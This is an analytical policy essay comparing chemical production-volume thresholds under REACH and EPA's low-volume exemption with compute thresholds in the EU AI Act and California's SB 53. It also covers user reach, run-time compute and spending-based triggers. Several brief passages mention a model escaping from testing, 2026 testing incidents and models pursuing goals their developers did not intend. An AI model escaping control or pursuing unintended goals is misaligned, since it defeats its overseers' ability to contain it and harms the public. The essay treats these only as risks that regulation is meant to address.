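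From July 2022 ECHA accepted late changes of tonnage band from companies that could document their volume for the preceding calendar year, according to its *Tonnage band changes may now be taken into account during dossier evaluation* (2022). In August 2024 the Board of Appeal found that ECHA was applying this test too mechanically. ECHA had refused a change by a registrant of 1,6-dichlorohexane because the company's volume the year before was still above 100 tonnes. ECHA's *Summary of the Decision of 13 August 2024* (2024) says that the previous year's volume was only one relevant factor, and that ECHA should have gathered evidence of abuse. ECHA now also asks for the current year's figures, and advises companies not to change bands because of a temporary drop in volume. Once a company receives the final decision, it must supply the required studies even if it stops making the substance.

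The Board's approach is fair to companies whose sales have really fallen. But a company that cuts its output from 110 tonnes to 99 for good commercial reasons reduces exposure by about a tenth and no longer has to provide any of the Annex IX studies, even though the workers who handled the 110 tonnes would still benefit from the results.

### Adding up a model's compute

Training compute is cumulative, so a developer cannot move back below a threshold by training less the next year. Recital 111 of the AI Act counts the computation used on activities meant to improve a model before deployment. It names pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is training material that a model produces. Suppose a developer uses:

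- 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training
- 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP to generate private synthetic data
- 0.8 × 10^24 FLOP for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The total is 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the EU threshold, although pre-training alone would have left the model 20% below it.

California's SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning but doesn't mention synthetic data, so a developer could more easily argue that the computation used to generate it falls outside the total.

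Heim and Koessler objected to cumulative counting partly because it is impractical. Developers fine-tune the same model many times, and much of this work happens at other companies. They also pointed out that nobody had shown a combined total predicts capability. However, leaving out later training now looks worse because much recent progress depends on it.

Neither law adds up compute across different models. A developer could train twenty models with 9 × 10^24 FLOP each, and every one would stay below the EU threshold. Ignoring the total is more defensible for models than for chemicals, because twenty weaker models don't add up to one very capable model, while five manufacturers making 9 tonnes each expose people to as much of a substance as one making 45 tonnes.

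### When a modifier becomes a provider

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that further trains someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model if it significantly changes the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. This depends on the case, but the guidelines generally presume a significant change if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

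For the 405-billion-parameter model, which was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the one-third criterion is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A company that fine-tunes the model with 10^22 FLOP uses less than a thousandth of that amount. The original developer can't use the criterion to avoid counting its own later training.

Outside companies often don't know how much compute the original model took. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that a company that cannot be expected to know or estimate the figure can use a substitute limit. This is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original is a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models. For the 405-billion-parameter model, the substitute limit would be 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the limit for a company that knew the real figure. The lower limit gives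 customers a reason to ask the original developer for the figure.

The new provider's documentation, copyright policy and summary of training content need to cover only the modification, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. If the original model has systemic risk, however, the new provider must meet all the duties for such models, including notifying the Commission.

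A third is a high threshold, given how much developers have gained from modest amounts of extra training. If another company had turned GPT-4o into the reasoning model o1, the guidelines would probably not have presumed it to be a provider, because the extra training seems to have taken far less than a third of the original compute. Successive changes can also add up. If three companies each added 10^25 FLOP to the 405-billion-parameter model, its total would rise from 3.8 × 10^25 to 6.8 × 10^25 FLOP without any of them using more than a third. The Commission could still decide that one of the changes was significant, but it would first have to learn about them.

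### EPA's tenfold increase

EPA introduced the LVE in 1985 with a limit of 1,000 kg a year. It proposed raising the limit to 10,000 kg in February 1993, held public hearings that April and issued the final rule in March 1995. Its main evidence for the increase was the good record of chemicals made at 1,000 to 10,000 kg a year.

EPA also estimated how many people the change might affect. Making a chemical exposed an average of about four workers at volumes up to 1,000 kg a year and eight at up to 10,000 kg. The averages for processing and use were 12 and 141. Among consumers, EPA expected the number of people exposed to rise tenfold but each person's dose to stay the same, because a shampoo contains the same concentration of a fragrance however many bottles the company sells. At 10,000 kg a year, a shampoo fragrance could reach 76 million people, an average of about 0.13 grams each.

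EPA acknowledged that exposures could be significant in some circumstances at either volume. To keep the risk low, it relied on its 30-day review and its power to refuse chemicals that may cause serious harm. EPA also raised the limit to cut costs. It expected this rule and three related ones to save the government $2.5 million to $3.1 million a year, and industry $0.4 million to $0.7 million, if companies submitted 2,000 new chemicals a year.

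Chemicals made at 1,000 to 10,000 kg had previously gone through the full premanufacture notice, and EPA could restrict the risky ones by order. Their good record therefore doesn't prove that a shorter review is enough, a weakness in the evidence that matters for AI too. EPA limited the danger of a shorter review by asking applicants for more information than before and keeping some review for every chemical. It also required holders of old exemptions to file a new notice, and get a new risk assessment, before making more than 1,000 kg.

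If the European Commission raised its compute threshold tenfold, developers of models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP would no longer have to notify it or assess systemic risks, unless the Commission designated their models individually. A mistake would therefore be harder to catch than under the LVE.

### When a proxy stops serving its purpose

An article from the Institute for Law & AI uses the term "governance misspecification" for a legal rule that relies unsuccessfully on a proxy. One example is a 1992 US law that required makers of digital audio recorders to pay royalties. Congress expected digital tape to become the usual format, and its definition of a digital musical recording left out anything stored on a computer hard drive. A court later held that the law did not cover an early MP3 player that copied music only from computers, and noted that this ruling would "effectively eviscerate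 the Act".

The wording of that law stayed the same while the technology changed, and a compute threshold can fail in the same way. Production volume is a modest predictor of exposure, but it doesn't get much worse with time. Ten tonnes of a solvent, used in the same way, causes about as much exposure today as in 2006, when the EU adopted the REACH bands. The difficulty of changing the bands is therefore less serious than it would be for a compute threshold. Their main flaws, such as ignoring how a chemical is used and how much of it other companies produce, were there from the start.

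Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the Act's compute threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and gives algorithmic improvements and "increased hardware efficiency" as examples of relevant developments. Heim and Koessler think the second example may rest on a misunderstanding, because cheaper or faster chips let more companies train a model with 10^25 FLOP but don't make that model more dangerous. The article also omits two developments they consider crucial: a better understanding of which models are risky, and changes in how well society can cope with them.

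The Commission has already raised one compute figure tenfold, though only in its guidelines. The working paper it released for consultation in 2025 suggested 10^22 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), and the final guidelines used 10^23.

California has no comparable power. Arnold and Bernardo (2025) warned the state's expert working group, in their comments *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, that laws would predictably fail without a way to update them. They noted that the final draft of the vetoed SB 1047 had none except an inflation adjustment. SB 53 does at least require a yearly review.

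### How many models the EU threshold will cover

A fixed threshold covers more models every year as training budgets grow. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many. They assumed that the total compute available for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of two estimates (3.4 and 6.3). They assigned 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the year's largest typically took about 90% of it.

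The most uncertain assumption was how much of a year's training compute the largest model would use. If it uses half, at most two models can be that large, but if it uses 5%, up to 20 can. Kumar and Manning ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values. The table gives the median and, in brackets, the range that contained 90% of the results.

| Models | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
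| Above 10^25 FLOP, total by year's end | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, total by year's end | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest model, new that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

The AI Act may regulate fewer models than the forecast suggests, because some developers won't offer their models in the EU and image or video models may not count as general-purpose. It may also regulate more, because the forecast leaves out companies that become providers by modifying a model. The forecast also relies on a database of notable models, which misses less prominent ones, so its medians are probably too low.

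Kumar and Manning checked their method against the years 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell within their ranges. This is weak support for the forecast, because they had fitted the method to data from the same years and because the database had no models above 10^25 FLOP before 2023 and only four by the end of that year.

Epoch AI's April 2025 count is a slightly better test of the forecast. Epoch AI counted 30 models above 10^25 FLOP, six of them released in the previous two months. At that pace, the total would have reached about 55 by the end of 2025, which is within the forecast range, though two months is a short period to extrapolate from. Outsiders will find the later years harder to check because developers of the leading closed models no longer publish the necessary figures.

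### Lowering or raising the threshold

The main argument for lowering a compute threshold is that algorithmic efficiency keeps improving. If it triples every year, a regulator who wants to keep covering equally capable models has to divide the threshold by three every year. The drawback is that a lower threshold covers many more models. At the end of 2023, Kumar and Manning's data contained four models above 10^25 FLOP, 19 above 10^24 and 54 above 10^23. Many of the additional developers would be startups or universities, which are least able to handle the paperwork.

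For this reason, Heim and Koessler think improvements in efficiency can also be an argument for raising the threshold. Cheaper computing adds to the pressure to raise it, because more companies can afford a large training run. They acknowledge that a regulator who raises the threshold only to save work accepts more risk.

The better argument for raising the compute threshold is that regulators may learn that the models it covers are fairly safe. Governments chose the current figures as a precaution, when nobody knew what the next models would be able to do. If several years of tests and use show that models trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP cause little harm, officials could spend their time on larger ones. People may also get better at defending themselves, for example by fixing software flaws that a model can find.

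Regulators should be careful with this evidence, as EPA should have been in 1995. A model may have done little harm because its developer tested it and added safeguards, and it might not have done either without the threshold. Test results from before the safeguards were added would be more convincing than a good safety record after release.

A threshold can also adjust automatically. Kumar and Manning suggest recording the size of the largest existing model every three months and covering any new model within a factor of ten of it. As the table shows, this would cover about 15 new models a year, so the regulator's workload would stay roughly constant. This approach suits a law meant to examine the newest and least understood models, but would work poorly for a law against a particular danger, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon doesn't become safer when a competitor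 trains a bigger one.

No adjustment to a compute threshold works well if developers differ too much in efficiency. A threshold low enough to include capable models from the most efficient developers also covers many weak models from less efficient ones. Arnold and Bernardo think it plausible that a threshold will come to include too many models while missing important ones. They recommend adding capability tests and letting regulators release individual models from some duties, for instance if a model has fallen out of use or has been deployed for months without materially contributing to a particular risk.

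They also suggest ways to make threshold changes less alarming to companies and legislators. Reviews could follow a fixed timetable, and the law could state its purpose and allow updates only to cover models that fit it, such as the most advanced ones in at least one field. A regulator could then lower the threshold to cover an unusually capable small model, but couldn't use the same power to regulate ordinary chatbots.

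## Whether the two proxies do the same job

Production volume and training compute do different jobs. A regulator that knows a company will make no more than 2,000 kg of a coating additive a year has a rough limit on exposure, but still has to find out whether the additive is toxic. Knowing that a model took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train instead gives the regulator a rough idea of what the model can do, leaving it to find out how many people will use the model.

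The two proxies therefore fail in different ways. A chemical made in small amounts can be extremely toxic, though it will usually harm few people. A model trained with little compute can be more capable than its compute suggests, or it can be an ordinary model that tens of millions of people use every day. A tonnage threshold would probably cover a chemical used that widely, because tonnage rises with sales.

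### Four models

The table applies the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and an invented threshold of 1 million users a month to four invented models. The last two columns show two ways of combining the two thresholds.

| Model | Training compute | Monthly users | Over the compute threshold? | Over the user threshold? | Covered if either is enough? | Covered if both are required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
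| Capable, widely used | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 50 million | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Capable, used only by the developer's staff | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 200 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Weaker, widely used | 3 × 10^24 FLOP | 50 million | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Weaker, little used | 3 × 10^24 FLOP | 5,000 | No | No | No | No |

A second threshold can widen or narrow a law. California's heaviest duties apply only to companies that exceed both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold, so the revenue threshold narrows the law.

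A threshold based on the number of users does not cover a model that only the developer's staff use, even though someone could steal that model or it could escape from a test. Heim and Koessler note that the number of users may be a poor indicator of the risk of theft before release, or of the risk from a model that pursues goals its developer did not intend.

A compute threshold misses the weaker model with 50 million users. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) argue in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* that such a model can still do harm through bias. It might give arguments against AI regulation whenever someone asks about it, or repeat gender stereotypes in the stories it writes. If slanted answers changed the vote of one user in 1,000, a model with 5,000 users would change 5 votes and a model with 50 million would change 50,000, even if it were well behind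 the frontier. Röttger and colleagues think wide use alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe, so these harms are probably less severe than those of the most capable models. They also think these harms are almost certainly happening already, whereas experts disagree about how likely the catastrophic ones are.

The two kinds of harm call for different duties. Protecting a model from theft, for example, does nothing about biased answers. Röttger and colleagues found that the four main categories of risk in the third draft of the EU's code of practice all came from advanced capabilities. They thought most of the duties were general enough to cover bias too. But a regulator that added popular models to the systemic-risk class would still give the developers of those models some duties that do little about bias.

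The table is based on the assumption that compute measures capability correctly. If the fourth model were unusually efficient and good at designing pathogens, it would be dangerous, but neither threshold would catch it; only a test of its capabilities would.

### When a small release is enough

A volume threshold works best when harm is proportional to the amount released. If 10 kg of a solvent does a tenth of the damage of 100 kg, a regulator loses fairly little by examining small makers less closely. This reasoning fails for a nerve agent or a microbe that can multiply. Chemical law relies less on volume when the hazard is severe. EPA must refuse a low-volume exemption (LVE) for a chemical that may cause serious effects under the expected conditions, even if the company wants to make only a few kilograms. REACH authorisation has no minimum tonnage.

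The same reasoning supports examining a capable model before many people use it, though more strongly for some dangers than for others. Limiting access helps against ordinary misuse, which depends heavily on the number of users. If one user in 10 million would try to use the model for a serious attack, there would be about five attempts among 50 million users and almost certainly none among 200.

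The risk of theft does not depend on how many users a model has, because a thief chooses a model for what it can do. One theft could give a dangerous model to people who would use it to do serious harm, even if the model had no customers. The testing incidents of 2026 also happened without any public use of the models in those tests. A regulator that waited for the number of users to rise would be too late to prevent theft or escape.

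### Caps, past facts and copies

A company that binds itself to a limit of 2,000 kg a year under an LVE may not make more until EPA approves a new notice, so the figure limits future exposure as well as predicting it. A REACH tonnage band is looser, because a company can move into the next band if it supplies more data.

Training compute measures the computation used to train a model, so it doesn't change when the model gains users. A closer equivalent of the LVE would be permission to serve a limited number of people. A developer might, for example, offer a model to 10,000 users after a short review and apply again before serving more. The European Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn, but the AI Act and the California and New York laws don't use a compute figure to cap how many people a developer may serve.

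A cap works only if the producer controls the supply. Someone has to make each kilogram of a chemical, so exposure normally falls when production stops, although persistent chemicals such as many PFAS are exceptions. A model that runs only on its developer's servers is even easier to withdraw, because the developer can switch it off for everyone at once and nothing is left in homes or rivers.

A developer that releases a model's weights (its trained parameters) gives up this control. At two bytes per parameter, the 405-billion-parameter model takes up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Anyone who has the file can copy it for almost nothing, and the developer can't recall the copies. The expensive hardware needed to run the model slows its spread but doesn't reverse it.

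Counting users also works less well for models whose weights have been released. Röttger and colleagues would count people who use such a model through a company that hosts it, but leave out individuals who run it privately, since they are probably too few to affect the total and can't reasonably be made to report. That is sensible for measuring how a biased model influences a population, but less reassuring for a model that could help someone build a weapon, since one private copy might be enough. A regulator that wants to test such a model has to do so before the developer releases the weights.

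### Closer counterparts of tonnage

The AI Act already contains a measure of use. Under recital 111, a model should count as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or a significant effect on the EU market because of its reach. The act presumes such an effect once a model has 10,000 registered business users.

This presumption resembles a tonnage band, but its unit, the registered business, is much less uniform than a kilogram. One business could be a freelance translator and another a bank that gives 20 million customers access to the model. The act's definition of systemic risk also refers to risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of models, as Röttger and colleagues quote it. A developer of a weak but popular model could therefore argue that the number of users is not enough to put the model in the class.

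Röttger and colleagues propose counting people instead. They define reach as the number of people who interact with a model directly, for instance by typing questions into a chatbot. Someone who reads an article the model wrote doesn't count, because otherwise every major model's reach would include nearly every internet user. Each company that offers a model would report monthly how many users sent it more than some small number of requests. For services that don't require registration, the company would count IP addresses.

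Many companies use a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the model. If a developer has 500 API customers and one of them runs a chat app with 3 million users, the developer sees only 500 users. If the company that runs the app also reports its users, the total is 3,000,500, which is about right except that it also counts the company itself as a user. An authority would add up these reports for each model. This is better than the REACH method of counting each manufacturer separately, because five companies that each served 900,000 people with the same model would together have up to 4.5 million users.

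Röttger and colleagues expect a sensible reporting threshold to lie in the thousands of users, which would cover hundreds of companies. They suggest that the number of users should affect a model's classification only when it is in the millions. Nobody knows enough about current use in the EU to choose the exact figures, so they recommend collecting reports for several months first. Public data such as download counts don't show how many people use a model in a given month, and surveys fail because most people don't know which version of a model they are using.

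The Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's science service, published the study in October 2025 in a collection that it expects to inform work under the AI Act. The proposal is the researchers' own, and they leave open whether the act allows the Commission to demand such reports.

User counts have several of the same strengths as tonnage. They rise and fall with actual use, and companies already keep most of the records. Heim and Koessler rate user counts as easy to measure and hard to evade. But nobody can know the user count before training, and companies can only sometimes estimate it before release.

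Run-time compute looks even more like production volume because it measures how much the model produces. An answer takes about two operations per parameter for each token. Suppose 50 million people each use the 70-billion-parameter model for 1,000 tokens a day:

2 × (7 × 10^10) × 1,000 × (5 × 10^7) × 365 ≈ 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP a year

That is about 40% of what it took to train the model. The total would be the same if 50,000 people each used a million tokens a day, although far fewer people would be exposed to any bias. A model with a tenth as many parameters could serve all 50 million for a tenth of the compute. Run-time compute therefore depends on both the size of the model and the amount of use. It might help identify groups that spend enormous computation on one hard problem, but a count of users is a better way to estimate how many people a model influences.

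User counts would work best alongside the compute filter and the tests that follow it, because they can show after release whether a less capable model has become important enough to examine. Heim and Koessler also suggest pairing compute with the number of users so that a law covers the most widely used models.

### Ability to pay

The clearest similarity between production volume and training compute is that both roughly indicate whether a company can afford the tests. A company that sells more of a chemical usually earns more from it, and a company that uses more training compute has to spend more. Heim and Koessler estimate the computing cost of a training run at about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, using what they call a rather optimistic rental price for chips. If testing and paperwork cost $1 million, they would add about 14% to the computing cost of the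 first run and 1.4% to that of the second.

Both proxies are only loosely linked to a company's financial resources. A company can earn more from 500 kg of a specialty chemical than from 50 tonnes of a cheap one. The cost of computing also keeps falling. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the compute a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years, so a training run that costs $7 million now would cost less than $2 million after a little over four years. Developers also pay for training compute before the model earns anything, whereas chemical producers usually earn revenue from their tonnage in the same year. A startup may have spent most of its investors' money on a training run and have few customers, which is a reason for the separate revenue tests in California and New York.

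A small company's limited ability to pay is a good reason to spare it expensive work, but it isn't evidence that the company's products are safe. Skipping the 28-day study saves money for a company that makes 8 tonnes of a substance a year, but it doesn't make the company's workers any safer. If the public wants the information and the company can't pay for it, a group of companies or the government could.

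### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, want regulation to apply to large AI developers based on measures of the company rather than the model. For example, they suggest covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the past calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

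They also argue that compute is getting harder to count. Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier point, and lawmakers have to decide whether the repeated work counts twice. If models learn continuously while people use them, all run-time compute might count as training. A developer could also use a covered model to find a more efficient design, then train a new model that stays below the threshold. States could answer these questions differently, so a model might be covered in one state but not in another.

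They also argue that many dangers don't come from any single model. An employee could sabotage a company's safety systems, or a foreign government could steal a secret training method. A company might have a powerful model that lacks knowledge of pathogens and a weaker one that has it, and the combination could be more dangerous than either alone. Dozens of small models working together raise a similar problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the company report regularly on new capabilities and precautions across all its models, so that nobody has to decide when a modified model becomes a new one.

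Some writers compare AI developers to banks rather than drug makers. A drug changes little after it leaves the factory, so a regulator can examine each drug. A bank's products can become risky overnight if its internal processes fail, so regulators supervise the whole bank. By this reasoning, most chemicals resemble drugs, and a model that its developer keeps updating on its own servers resembles a bank. A model with released weights falls somewhere between, because the developer can no longer change the released copies but other people can.

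Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss the objection that a company might divide its spending among subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion. They answer that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that attempts would be obvious in an industry with so few leading developers. They also discuss a more serious objection, that dangerous capabilities could spread to companies far below the threshold. They admit they have no very good answer to this, but they recommend strengthening critical infrastructure against attack and say that the leading developers would still need special attention.

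Defenders of compute thresholds can press the second objection. A newcomer that spends $300 million in a year and trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations would exceed the US compute thresholds but not the proposed spending threshold. Arnold and Bernardo, writing three months before Ball and Ramakrishnan, preferred combining compute with other measures to basing thresholds on the developer. They argued that the special problems of advanced models come from the models themselves, whereas the companies that make them vary widely. They also anticipated the point about run-time compute, arguing that more computation per answer improves results, but that when two models get the same amount, the one with more training compute still tends to do better.

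A spending threshold is well suited to dangers that arise from how a large company operates, but it would be a poor replacement for a compute threshold, which is well suited to finding a capable model whoever made it. Relying on spending alone would be like supervising the largest chemical manufacturers closely while ignoring a small firm with a new and very toxic product. A law can combine the two thresholds, as Ball and Ramakrishnan accept when they describe a trigger based partly on compute and partly on spending as a possible intermediate step. SB 53, which California enacted two months after their paper, has a similar structure but uses revenue instead of spending.

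### Published comparisons with chemicals and drugs

A few writers have compared AI rules with chemical or drug law, but mostly with parts other than volume thresholds. *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation*, a blog post presented as a thought experiment, uses REACH as a model for regulating AI applications such as facial recognition and self-driving cars. Companies would register their systems, test them by agreed methods, and share data and costs. The post doesn't discuss tonnage or compute. Sharing suits chemicals better than AI, because two companies that make the same solvent can rely on the same toxicity study, while two models of the same size may behave differently. As the post notes, few AI applications may have similar enough data needs for this.

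Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examine proposals to license advanced AI as the US Food and Drug Administration licenses medicines in *An FDA for AI?*. They define approval regulation as a system in which a company must test its product and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. Neither an LVE nor a REACH registration fully meets this definition, because an LVE requires no new tests and a REACH registration requires no safety review before sale.

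Carpenter and Ezell say that drug approval relies on conditions that AI may not meet. A drug is a particular molecule, so the regulator can identify it and can usually tell who is developing and testing it. The regulator also knows where to look for most of the harm. For example, researchers have studied liver damage from drugs for decades and have good ways to measure it. The possible harms of an advanced model are less well known, its risks may spread from one place to another, and several companies may have a part in building and using it. Training compute doesn't solve these problems, since regulators can use it to identify models that may deserve tests but not to choose the tests. Carpenter and Ezell don't reject approval for AI, but think that regulators would first have to learn from lighter rules and better testing methods.

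*AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) looked for useful case studies by scoring US federal agencies on five measures, including how many staff have doctorates, how heavily the agency has fined large companies, and how often its rules mention risk assessment and uncertainty. On a combined scale from 0 to 1, EPA came first with 1 and the Federal Reserve second with 0.54. This is a reason to study EPA, which has long dealt with uncertain hazards, but the paper says that a high score is not an endorsement. EPA's highest-scoring regulation concerned hazardous air pollutants, and the scores don't measure whether an exemption for small production volumes works well, even for chemicals.
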